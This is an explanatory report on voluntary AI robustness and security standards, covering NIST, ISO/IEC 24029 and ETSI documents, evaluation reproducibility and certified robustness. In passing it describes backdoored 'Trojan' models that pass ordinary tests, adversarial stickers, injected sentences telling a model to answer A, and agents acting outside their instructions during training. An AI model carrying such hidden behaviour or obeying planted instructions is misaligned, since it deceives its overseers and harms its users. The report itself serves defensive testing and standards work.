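# Voluntary standards for AI robustness and security, and how to make AI evaluations reproducible

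## What are AI robustness, security and reproducibility, and who writes standards for them?

AI robustness is how well an AI system maintains its performance when its inputs or operating conditions change, whether by accident or because of an adversary. AI security is the protection of an AI system, its data and its users against deliberate attack. Both are assessed mostly by testing. A test result is reproducible when other testers, in other places or with other equipment, get much the same result under stated conditions. Standards bodies and government institutes publish documents on how to build robust and secure systems and how to test them. Most of these documents are voluntary, so developers don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

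### Robustness and security

A car's camera system that reads road signs can fail in robustness, security or both. If heavy rain blurs the picture and the system mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, robustness has failed without any attack. If someone puts a few stickers on the sign so that the system misreads it but a human driver would not, both robustness and security have failed. If a thief copies the system's trained parameters from the maker's servers, only security has failed, because the system still reads signs as well as before.

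Robustness and security overlap, but a robustness test can miss security problems. Good scores in bad weather are weak evidence that an image-recognition system will withstand an attacker's stickers, because the attacker searches for a picture that the system gets wrong. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "robustness" to mean withstanding such things as noise and "domain shift", where a system is given data of a different kind from the data it learned from. The plan treats security separately, with the example of TrojAI, a research programme in which NIST set a challenge on sabotaged models. An adversary who can interfere with a model's training can plant a hidden behaviour in it, called a "Trojan". Research teams submitted programs to detect Trojans, and NIST measured their accuracy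 on data that it had kept back. A model with a Trojan may do well on every ordinary robustness test because nothing in the test triggers the hidden behaviour.

### Who writes the standards and who runs the tests

A standard, in the strict sense, is a document of rules, definitions or requirements that a recognised standards organisation has made by consensus. The main international source of AI standards is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), so its documents are labelled ISO/IEC. The committee's members are national bodies, which send experts to draft the text and then vote on it. The British Standards Institution (BSI) represents the United Kingdom and also publishes British standards. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit, represents the United States. It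 accredits the American organisations that write standards but does not write any itself. In Europe, the regional bodies CEN and CENELEC have a similar role, and the EU has asked them for standards to support its AI Act.

NIST is a measurement institute inside the US Department of Commerce, not a standards body, despite its name. It has tested what people now call AI since the late 1960s, when it began with automated fingerprint identification, and by 2021 it had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. NIST issues guidelines, which are recommended practice published on its own authority, usually after public comment. Its staff also lead or join the committees that write consensus standards. These kinds of document differ in how much agreement is behind them. In the 2021 plan, NIST said that no single meaningful evaluation could measure all of AI.

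NIST does not regulate AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts it with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. NIST has no such power over AI developers, and it tests a company's model before release only if the company agrees. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering tests both before and after a model's release.

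Such testing is the main work of government AI institutes, a newer kind of body. The UK has the AI Security Institute, and the US has a centre within NIST. In November 2024 the US centre founded an international network of these institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US as members. The Network works on the science of evaluation and does not write ISO-style standards. In February 2026 it published a list of practices for automated tests that its members agree on, along with the questions they had left open.

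### NIST's AI centre

The American centre has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* set out plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told an advisory committee that month that the centre would stay within NIST. The latest name comes from an executive order of 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order requires every federal agency to write "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "artificial intelligence". The White House's stated reason was that the old term implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. The centre became the Center for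 Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name Reuters used on 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The order did not change the legal definition of AI, so "SI" in a US document of late 2026 covers the same technology that "AI" covered before.

The centre has kept much of its mandate under its new name. The duties that SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed in June 2025 begin with guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, help for industry in developing voluntary standards, and voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still lists all of these. CAISSI also leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and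 chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries, looks for backdoors in the latter, and develops test methods with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The last duty listed is to represent American interests abroad, which includes working for "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That goal is in tension with measurement work whose results other countries are supposed to be able to accept.

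ABC News reported in November 2026 that CAISSI had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST has since listed a new CAISSI draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. ABC News also reported that officials at the centre had recently begun to report informally to the White House. Some critics fear that findings could now be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others expect the closer connection to bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The worry about independence is a practical reason to make government tests reproducible, because outside laboratories could then check the results instead of taking them on trust.

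### One test question, from prompt to score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. Suppose one includes the question "Which planet has the shortest year?" The options are Venus (A), Mercury (B), Mars (C) and Earth (D), and the answer key lists B.

Software called a harness reads the item from a file and turns it into a prompt. It may add an instruction ("reply with one letter") or put a few solved examples in front. It then sends the model the prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is.

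At the other end is a model or, more often, a system. The model is the trained network alone, a very large set of numbers that turns a text into probabilities for the next piece of text. A system, such as a company's chatbot, is the model plus whatever its developer has built around it, including standing instructions, filters and perhaps a search tool. Testers call the surrounding software a scaffold when it lets the model use tools and act in a loop as an agent.

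The model replies, "Mercury, which goes round the Sun in 88 days." This is right, but it doesn't contain the letter B. Its mark depends on the grader, which is the program, person or other language model that scores the answer. A simple program that looks for the letter would give the reply 0, while a person would give it 1. The harness records the mark, goes on to the next item, and at the end reports the average as the model's score.

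The evaluation protocol consists of the items, prompts, model settings, tools, number of runs and scoring used in this chain. Two laboratories can use the same benchmark on the same model and still follow different protocols. For example, one may have noticed the missing letters and made the instruction firmer. Adjusting prompts, settings and tools in this way, so that a test shows what a model can do, is called elicitation. A robustness test typically runs each item twice, once as written and once with a change such as spelling mistakes or a planted sentence telling the model to answer A. The tester then compares the two scores.

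### Repeatability and reproducibility

Computer scientists have defined "reproducibility" in contradictory ways. In *A Metrological Perspective on Reproducibility in NLP* (natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers), Belz collected a number of definitions and found that no two fully agreed. Drummond used the word to mean getting the same result by different means, while Rougier and colleagues meant something close to the opposite, running the same software on the same data and getting the same result. Belz proposed replacing all of these with definitions that other sciences already use, from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the reference dictionary of the science of measurement.

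In that vocabulary both terms are kinds of precision, that is, of closeness between repeated measurements. Repeatability is precision when the procedure, the operators, the measuring system, the operating conditions and the place all stay the same and the measurements follow one another within a short time. Reproducibility is precision when conditions such as the place, the operators or the measuring systems differ. Belz writes this compactly. Each measurement Mᵢ takes a measurand m (the quantity one wants to know), an object O, a time tᵢ and a set of conditions, and returns a value vᵢ:

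Repeatability: R₀ = Precision(v₁, …, vₙ), where Mᵢ : (m, O, tᵢ, C) → vᵢ

Reproducibility: R = Precision(v₁, …, vₙ), where Mᵢ : (m, O, tᵢ, Cᵢ) → vᵢ

The two lines differ only in the small i on the C. Every measurement in the first line shares one set of conditions, while at least one condition varies in the second.

Reproducibility is therefore a property of a set of measurements, not of a model or a benchmark. The claim "this result is reproducible" is incomplete without the conditions of measurement, so the vocabulary states that a specification "should give the conditions changed and unchanged, to the extent practical".

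One of Belz's own cases shows how much this matters. In 2018 Vajjala and Rama published programs that grade essays by language learners, and in 2020 four other teams tried to reproduce the programs' scores on weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. One version of the program has eight scores, the original and seven from the other teams. Seven of the eight lie between 0.658 and 0.693, even though some testers changed the random seeds, the computing environment or the way of splitting the data. The eighth, 0.391, came from Caines and Buttery when they used their own code. They had got 0.659 with the original code.

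The score was reproducible when the seed or computer changed but, on this evidence, not when the code was rewritten. Caines and Buttery also split the data differently for the second figure, but other teams changed the split too and stayed within the narrow band, so the code is the more likely cause. Reporting only that "seven of eight attempts succeeded" would have hidden the most useful finding, which is that the score held up under some changes and not others.

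Belz argues that repeatability has to come first because it supplies the baseline for comparing laboratories. If one laboratory's score moves by two points from one day to the next with nothing changed, a two-point gap between that laboratory and another is no sign that they tested differently. Some variation nearly always remains. In an earlier survey, Belz and colleagues compared 513 pairs of original and reproduced scores and found that only 14% were exactly the same, so it is more useful to measure statistically how close two results are than to ask whether they are identical. Of the reproductions that differed, 60% came out worse than the original, whereas chance alone should give about half. Belz suspects that researchers tend to publish their luckier runs.

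### Agreement on the wrong quantity

A test is valid when it measures what its users think it measures, and reproducibility does not guarantee that. For the simplest version of the essay-grading program, Vajjala and Rama reported a score of 0.428, and one of the other teams got 0.426. The remaining six scores ranged from 0.493 to 0.600. Three of the reproduction papers pointed to a probable cause. The evaluation code seemed to compute macro-F1, which gives every grade equal weight, instead of weighted F1, which gives more weight to grades with more essays. Belz thinks this may explain the spread. If so, the two matching scores were both macro-F1, which nobody had meant to report.

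Tests of today's models can go wrong in the same way. If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, ten laboratories may all measure 97%, but they will have measured the model's memory instead of its skill. Similarly, if a developer trains a system to refuse 500 published attacks and testers everywhere try those same attacks, they will all report that none succeeded, but they won't learn how the system responds to other attacks.

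Repeating a test does not reveal such faults, because each laboratory copies the fault along with the protocol. A stricter protocol can even make them harder to find, since it removes the stray differences, such as a rewritten grader or a fresh set of questions, that might have exposed them. To check validity, a tester has to change something on purpose, by writing new items, measuring the same property by another method, or comparing the scores with how the system performs in actual use. It also helps to state beforehand what the property is. NIST's 2021 plan starts with the property to be measured, then moves to the metric and the method, so that others can dispute whether a metric fits the property before anyone runs a test.

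## What kinds of voluntary document can a standards body issue?

A voluntary document can define terms, describe a process, list protective measures or specify exactly what a test contains. A company that says it "follows NIST" may mean that it has adopted some definitions, or that it has put several hundred security measures in place.

NIST numbers its AI publications mostly by type. In its list of publication series, last updated in March 2025, AI 100 numbers are for reports, AI 200 for guides, AI 300 for recommendations and specifications, AI 400 for use cases and test packages, AI 600 for a profile of its risk framework and AI 700 for evaluation reports. NIST's AI centre uses the AI 800 numbers. Nearly all of these documents are guidelines, not standards in the strict sense.

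An outsider, such as an auditor, a customer or another laboratory, can check compliance with some types much better than with others:

| Type of document | What it fixes | How specific it is | Can an outsider check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology or attack taxonomy | Names and definitions | Precise, but only about words | Only whether a report uses the terms as defined |
| Risk management framework | The steps of managing risk | General | Whether records exist, not whether the risk is low |
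| Security control catalogue or profile | Protective measures, or the outcomes they serve | Medium to high | Often, one measure at a time |
| Guideline for developers | Recommended practices | Medium | Only as far as the developer gives access |
| Guide to designing tests | The steps of building a test | General | The steps, but hardly the quality of the test |
| Reference data or test service | Data, task and scoring rule | High | Yes, by scoring the same system again |
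| Zero draft | Text for a standards organisation to work on | Varies with the topic | Not yet, since the text will change |

### Terminology and attack taxonomies

A standards body can issue a taxonomy, a classification with agreed names. Laboratories can use it to describe the attacks they tried on a model. This is useful because two laboratories may both report that a model withstood attack even though one tried far harder than the other.

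NIST's current example is SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026), a draft dated 9 November 2026 and open for comment until 18 December. It sorts attacks by the type of machine-learning method, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. The stage separates a Trojan, which someone plants during training, from a sticker on a road sign, which fools a finished system. The attacker's knowledge matters just as much to a tester, because someone with a copy of a model's parameters can calculate where it is weak, while someone who can only send it questions has to use trial and error. A model that withstands attackers who can only question it may still fall to one who has the parameters, so "withstood attack" means little unless the report describes the attacker in these terms.

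The draft's main new material is on agents. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agentic systems and their mitigations. It now has a separate index of agentic attacks alongside the general one, so someone writing a test plan can cite a single entry instead of a whole report. It also has a glossary, whose terms NIST hopes later standards and practice guides will use.

The vocabulary has taken years to develop and is still changing. NIST released a first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in October 2019 and took comments until January 2020. It replaced that draft on 8 March 2023 with a new one, AI 100-2, which was due to stay open for comment until 30 September (Mitchell, 2023, *NIST opens lengthy comment period on developing AI security-related taxonomy and terminology*). The first full edition followed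 in January 2024, more than four years after the first draft. The second edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), came out in March 2025 and, according to NIST, updated and restructured the part on generative AI. NIST now calls the AI 100-2 series "historical". A test report that cites the taxonomy therefore needs to give the edition.

A taxonomy defines terms but contains no instruction to test anything, so nobody can pass or fail it. A developer could use every term correctly while describing a system with no defences.

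### Risk management frameworks

A risk management framework sets out how an organisation should find and handle risks. NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system and its setting), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on what the measurements show). Each function has outcomes for the organisation to reach. One outcome under "measure" is that the organisation has evaluated the system's security and resilience and documented the result.

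A company could meet that outcome with a month of attacks by specialists or an afternoon's run of a public benchmark, and an auditor would find an evaluation on file either way. The framework sets no pass mark and lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, so a hospital and a games studio can both use it. As a result, two organisations that "follow the AI RMF" may have no comparable results.

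In July 2024 NIST added a companion for generative AI, the Generative AI Profile. America's AI Action Plan, a White House policy document of July 2025, called on NIST to revise the framework by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in a presentation of 27 March 2026. None of the three topics concerns robustness or security, so removing them should by itself change little in the parts that testers use.

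### Control catalogues and profiles

Computer security has more detailed documents, and NIST is now adapting them to AI. The oldest is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls, which are protective measures such as giving each user and program only the access its task requires. US federal agencies must use the catalogue, while other organisations can choose to. A companion volume gives a procedure for assessing each control, with the records to examine, the people to interview and the mechanisms to test. An outsider with access to the organisation can therefore check which controls are in place.

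For AI, NIST plans a series of overlays. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) describes an overlay as a tailored baseline, meaning a selection of controls fitted to the risks of one kind of system. *NIST concept paper details plans to develop AI-focused overlays of foundational publications* (Friedman, 2025) reports that the August 2025 plan had five use cases and that the overlays would also cover components such as training data, model weights (the trained parameters) and configuration settings. Executive Gov lists generative AI, predictive AI, single agents and groups of agents among the use cases. A company that lets an agent manage staff calendars would use the single-agent overlay to find which of the catalogue's controls matter most. NIST published a draft outline in January 2026.

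The Cyber AI Profile builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0, which lists desirable security outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A NIST "community profile" applies this framework to interests that a group of organisations share, and earlier ones served manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) go through the framework's outcomes and propose priorities and points to consider for each of three purposes: securing the components of AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. They don't intend the profile to replace any existing framework, and they describe the overlays as the part that deals with implementation. An organisation would thus use the profile to decide which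 outcomes come first and an overlay to choose the controls.

The profile has had plenty of input and has moved slowly. NIST published a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop that April and three working sessions in August and September, and released a preliminary draft on 16 December, with comments due by 30 January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that more than 6,500 people had contributed by the draft's release, but that first reactions were mixed. One complaint was that the draft had no guidance for arrangements in which one AI directs the work of others. In May 2026 Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's security engineering and risk management group, expected the profile to come out "sometime this summer". But on 3 August Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) still described the January workshop as input to "the next draft" in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile"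 Hybrid Workshop*.

Even a draft without pass marks can influence how companies are judged. *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs could use the profile as a de facto benchmark for whether a company took reasonable care. A court would then have to treat the profile's priorities as requirements.

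ETSI's EN 304 223 covers a similar subject to the Cyber AI Profile but contains requirements. ETSI is one of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, along with CEN and CENELEC, and it has adopted the document as a European Standard. The standard sets out thirteen principles for the security of AI models and systems from design to end of life. Each principle has provisions with "shall", which are requirements, and provisions with "should", which are recommendations. An assessor can mark each "shall" provision as met or not met, which the Cyber AI Profile doesn't allow. These provisions mostly cover what developers do. For example, developers have to test a system's security before they release it, but the standard sets no maximum share of attacks that may succeed. Two systems could therefore both conform and differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

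### Guidelines for developers

AI 800-1 has a narrower audience, the companies that build large general-purpose models. It covers what a developer should do about the risk that people will deliberately misuse its model to cause harm. The first draft, published in July 2024, had seven objectives, including protecting the model from theft, measuring the risk of misuse and making sure the company has the risk under control before release. Each objective came with recommended practices and suggestions for how a developer could document that it had followed them.

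These practices are more concrete than the outcomes in the AI RMF, but most of them happen inside the company. An outsider can read a published safety report but can't see who has access to the model's parameters, or which test results the company left out, without the company's cooperation.

NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), its AI centre's page for such documents, lists AI 800-1 as a second public draft, with comments due by 15 March 2025. NIST still cited it as a draft in its plans for the overlays in August 2025. In March 2026 the centre was preparing two more guidelines for developers, one on agent security and one on preventing distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which the centre wrote with the US security agencies NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for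 incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The practices are grouped into five stages, from preparation to reporting.

### Guides to designing tests

Evaluators often shorten testing, evaluation, verification and validation to "TEVV". Verification usually means checking a system against its specification, and validation means checking that it suits its intended use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) is a draft guide for organisations that want to build their own assessments. NIST released it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

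The name alludes to the decathlon, in which athletes compete in ten events. A "TEVV-Athlon" is an assessment made up of several "Events" and "Tools". These produce data on "Blocks", which UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework* describes as the measurement domains the organisation has chosen. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, names the four stages: articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

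Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to tell patients how to prepare for an operation. In the first stage, the hospital writes down what it needs to know, perhaps whether patients get correct instructions and whether the chatbot passes urgent symptoms to a nurse. In the second, it defines what to measure and builds the assessment. Three Events might be a set of 300 questions written by nurses, a session in which staff try to mislead the chatbot, and a two-week trial with volunteers. The Tools could be a marking sheet and a patient questionnaire, and the Blocks could be "correct advice" and "timely handover". In the third stage, the hospital runs the assessment and collects the data.

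The last stage is to interpret the results together, which people tend to neglect when they have a benchmark score. The chatbot may have answered 96% of the nurses' questions correctly, while volunteers in the trial forgot to mention their medicines and got advice that was wrong for them. The hospital might conclude that it has enough evidence to use the chatbot for simple operations, but not for patients who take several drugs.

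NIST's draft contains an example assessment and practical guidance, but no list of tests that every system must pass. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents the framework as a deliberate alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, agrees with this approach and points to the draft's discussion of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For that reason, NIST recommends several complementary methods, including tests under real conditions. Marks worries that companies will turn the framework into a checklist anyway and announce that a system has "passed TEVV". He would ask what the testers wanted to learn, why they chose these measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they left untested.

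This freedom makes results hard to compare. Two hospitals that follow the same four stages will design different assessments of the same chatbot, and a difference between their results will reveal little about the chatbot. UMBC's notice promises "repeatable evidence", but whether another laboratory could repeat one of these assessments depends on how much the first hospital wrote down. The vocabulary is also unsettled, and the first point on which NIST asked for comments was how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Another NIST draft, AI 800-2, is more specific about one kind of test, the automated benchmark.

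### Reference data and test services

A standards body can also supply the test itself, as NIST does with the evaluation plans for its GenAI programme. The plan for the 2025 Text Challenge, dated 18 September 2025 in NIST's *Search Publications*, covers three roles. Generators produce text, prompters write instructions for the generators, and discriminators try to tell machine text from human text. Every team in a role works on the same task, and NIST scores the entries by the same rules, so a competitor who doubts a result can ask for the same output to be scored again.

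NIST was also preparing a kit for forensic examiners who have to judge whether a recording is a deepfake. Its March 2026 presentation cited a lack of standard American guidelines and a lack of trust in tools that nobody had benchmarked. The first kit, planned for September 2026, would contain tools, data and a benchmark system. The Action Plan had suggested going further by developing the programme into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark.

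Some reference data works only while it stays secret. In July 2026 NIST announced a service that grades AI models. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the service uses exclusive data, and *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) reports that it starts with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

Test packages leave less room for interpretation than any other type of document, but they are also the narrowest. A good score at spotting machine-written text is no evidence of an ability to spot forged photographs. Test packages also become outdated quickly, because a detector that works on text from one year's models may fail on text from the next year's.

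### Which NIST documents are final

Several of the documents that companies and lawyers cite most are still drafts. The AI RMF, the Generative AI Profile and the 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy are final. NIST has also published AI 800-3, on statistical models for evaluations, and AI 800-4, on monitoring systems after release. AI 800-1, AI 800-2 and AI 200-2 were drafts when NIST last reported on them. On 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news included no final version of these three, but the list is incomplete, since it lacks the November draft of the taxonomy.

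A new series, SP 2400, has appeared since the executive order of 29 September 2026 on "super intelligence". The taxonomy is the only document known to have moved there from an AI number. The other draft in the series is SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift. NIST put it out for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). It is not a new version of AI 800-1, despite the similar number. The AI-numbered drafts all predate the order, and it is unclear whether they will keep their numbers once final.

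### Zero drafts and the road to a standard

None of the NIST documents so far is a consensus standard. A consensus standard starts as a proposal to a standards organisation, whose members then negotiate the text. In ISO and IEC, consensus means that no important party still opposes the text on a substantial point after a process that has tried to take every view into account. It doesn't require unanimity. At the main ballot, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication.

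A "zero draft" is NIST's attempt to shorten the process of writing a standard. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, calls the project "pre-standardization". NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it and hands the result to a standards organisation, whose committee can then start from a nearly complete text. People who would never join a committee can contribute by email or at a listening session.

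NIST announced its zero-draft pilot in March 2025 and took up two of the four topics it had offered, TEVV and the documentation of datasets and models. NIST (2025) then published a detailed outline of the TEVV text and asked for comments by 12 September. TechNet (2025), a trade association of technology companies, welcomed the idea of an overarching framework. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted more emphasis on adversarial evaluation, which uses tests with a deliberate attacker. By 30 July 2026, according to NIST, the documentation text had become a public draft, with comments due by 16 September, but TEVV was still an outline. Neither had yet gone to a standards organisation.

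Once NIST hands the text over, the committee may rewrite or reject it. NIST said in the outline that it did not expect to maintain the document afterwards, and that it would have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body of ISO/IEC.

EN 304 223 went from a draft government code to a European Standard in about twenty months. The British government published the draft code of practice on the security of AI in May 2024, asked for comments over the summer, and issued the final version in January 2025. ETSI turned the code into a technical specification that April and had made it a European Standard by the start of 2026. A committee can therefore move fairly fast when it gets a finished text. The subject probably helped too, because keeping an inventory of systems and controlling access to them are long-established practices in computer security,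 while there is less agreement on how to test AI.

### Speed against consensus

NIST can publish quickly because it does so on its own authority. It gave the public 39 days to comment on the 2026 taxonomy, 45 days for the Cyber AI Profile and 60 days for the TEVV-Athlon. It can also replace a wrong or outdated document without a vote. It posted a corrected version of the 2025 taxonomy on 1 April 2025, within weeks of publication, and noted another error in June.

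But commenters don't get a vote. NIST reads their letters and then decides for itself, so a government or company that disagrees with the outcome has no particular reason to accept it. This matters a good deal for tests used in more than one country, because a laboratory in Tokyo is more likely to adopt a definition that the Japanese national body helped negotiate than one that an American agency wrote.

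NIST says the two demands it hears most often are for standards to be written soon and for a much wider range of experts to help write them. These demands conflict. Zero drafts move part of the debate to a stage before the formal process begins, which makes it easier for people to take part. It won't be clear whether they also save time until a committee has worked on one, since its members may want to reopen questions that NIST thought it had settled.

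### General text against checkable text

A standards body could write a general or a specific rule for a camera system that reads road signs. A general rule might be "Test the system's robustness before release." It would suit almost any AI system and may still make sense in twenty years, but a developer can satisfy it with a very poor test. A specific rule might be "Accuracy on these 1,000 photographs may fall by no more than two percentage points when this program adds rain to them." Any laboratory that has the photographs and the program can check whether a system meets this rule, but it applies only to road signs and rain, and a developer could train the system on images made with the same program.

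NIST has chosen to keep its TEVV zero draft general. The outline excludes detailed technical specifications and prescriptive advice on methods because the field is changing too fast. It also lets each organisation set its own requirements and objectives. An auditor could then check whether a company meets its own requirements, but would have no basis for calling them too weak. General text is also easier to agree on, since committee members who use rival test methods can all accept a framework that allows each of them.

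A standards body can combine the two by keeping the general text in a standard and putting the numbers in a separate document that experts can replace more often. The planned TEVV text would work this way alongside more specific ISO/IEC standards on AI testing. ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, is closer to a rule that a laboratory could check.

The documentation zero draft avoids part of the problem because it consists largely of lists of fields that the public description of a model or dataset should or could include. NIST could write these lists without deciding which test method is best, and an outsider can easily see whether a company has left a field empty. But somebody still has to check the claims in the fields. If a company reports 94% accuracy, for example, somebody has to rerun the test to find out whether the figure is right.

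## Can robustness be written as a requirement that a tester can check?

A tester can check a robustness requirement if it states which system it covers, which changes or attackers the system must withstand, what to measure, what result counts as a pass and how confident the tester has to be. These are fairly easy to specify for noise, bad weather and typing errors, but harder for an attacker who can write anything. The requirement then has to limit the attacker's knowledge, time and number of attempts, and a pass is evidence only about attackers within those limits.

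### What the requirement has to state

The rule about adding rain to 1,000 photographs of road signs specifies the change (rain from a particular program), the measure (accuracy) and the threshold (a fall of two percentage points). It doesn't define what counts as part of the system. If the car hands control to the driver whenever the picture is unclear, a tester needs to know whether a handover counts as a failure. The rule also lacks a confidence level. It doesn't need one if it concerns only those 1,000 photographs, but a buyer will want to know how the system performs on other rainy roads, and for that purpose the photographs are only a sample.

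ISO/IEC 24029 Part 1 (ISO, 2021) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which no test could confirm. It also gives an example of a badly stated goal, that a network should be robust to inputs unlike its training data. A network might meet this goal completely or not at all, depending on which inputs the tester picks. The improved version limits the inputs to the same domain, meaning the kind of input the system is for, and points to a list of metrics. It still has no threshold, so two testers with the same measurements could disagree about whether the system passed.

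A requirement needs to define the domain as carefully as the threshold. The draft of Part 3 (ISO, 2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany. Background voices and a cheap microphone are difficult conditions inside its domain, while Austrian German is outside it. A tester may still want to measure how well the system recognises Austrian German, but a poor result would not mean that the system had failed at its intended task.

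### The three approaches in ISO/IEC 24029

Part 1 sorts the ways of assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical methods:

| Approach | Example for a road-sign reader | What the result covers | Where ISO/IEC treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Compare accuracy on photographs with and without rain | Inputs like those in the sample | Part 1, and in detail in Part 3 |
| Formal | Prove that no change below a certain size alters the reading | Every input in a defined set | Part 1, and in detail in Part 2 |
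| Empirical | Drive the car for a month and have experts judge its behaviour | The conditions of the trial | Part 1 |

Part 1 is a technical report, so it describes methods and contains no requirements. Part 2 has been an International Standard since August 2023. ISO still lists Part 3 as under development. Voting on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to Serbia's national standards institute.

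Statistical methods are the natural starting point when several laboratories have to check a requirement. According to ISO, they produce reproducible measures on specified datasets, whereas the results of empirical methods may not be reproducible because they include subjective judgement. ISO recommends using both together, since none of the methods assesses robustness as a whole.

Neither Part 2 nor the draft of Part 3 sets a pass mark for any particular system. The Part 3 draft requires an organisation to document the domain, choose a threshold before the test and justify the choice. It also requires tests on meaningful combinations of changes, such as rain at dusk, and further tests once the system is in use. ISO/IEC 24029 therefore explains how to write a robustness requirement but, like the AI RMF, leaves each organisation to set its own numbers.

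### Formal proof within a distance

Formal methods give the strongest kind of result, because they cover every input in a set, including those that no tester thought of trying. The usual property is local, which means that it concerns the surroundings of one input. Let g be a classifier, x a photograph and δ a change to its pixels. The classifier is robust at x within distance r if

g(x + δ) = g(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < r.

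The distance ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A proof for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover other photographs, so a requirement must also specify what share of a test set has to satisfy the property.

In Part 2, ISO (2023) requires a robustness criterion to define at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. A formal check can prove the property, find a counterexample or reach no conclusion. An inconclusive result needs its own rule, because a network that the software failed to analyse has neither passed nor failed.

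Large networks are hard to analyse directly. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided this problem by building a new classifier around an existing network. The new classifier makes many copies of a photograph, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on every copy, and returns the most common answer. The method works with any network, however large, because the proof of robustness assumes nothing about what happens inside it.

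Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives the answer "stop sign" on a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. The smoothed classifier will then keep that answer for every change smaller than the certified radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

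The formula comes from the worst case for a change of a given size. Changing the photograph by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. If a network's answer is "stop sign" with probability p before the shift, the probability afterwards is, in the worst case, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). This stays above one half, and "stop sign" stays the most common answer, as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

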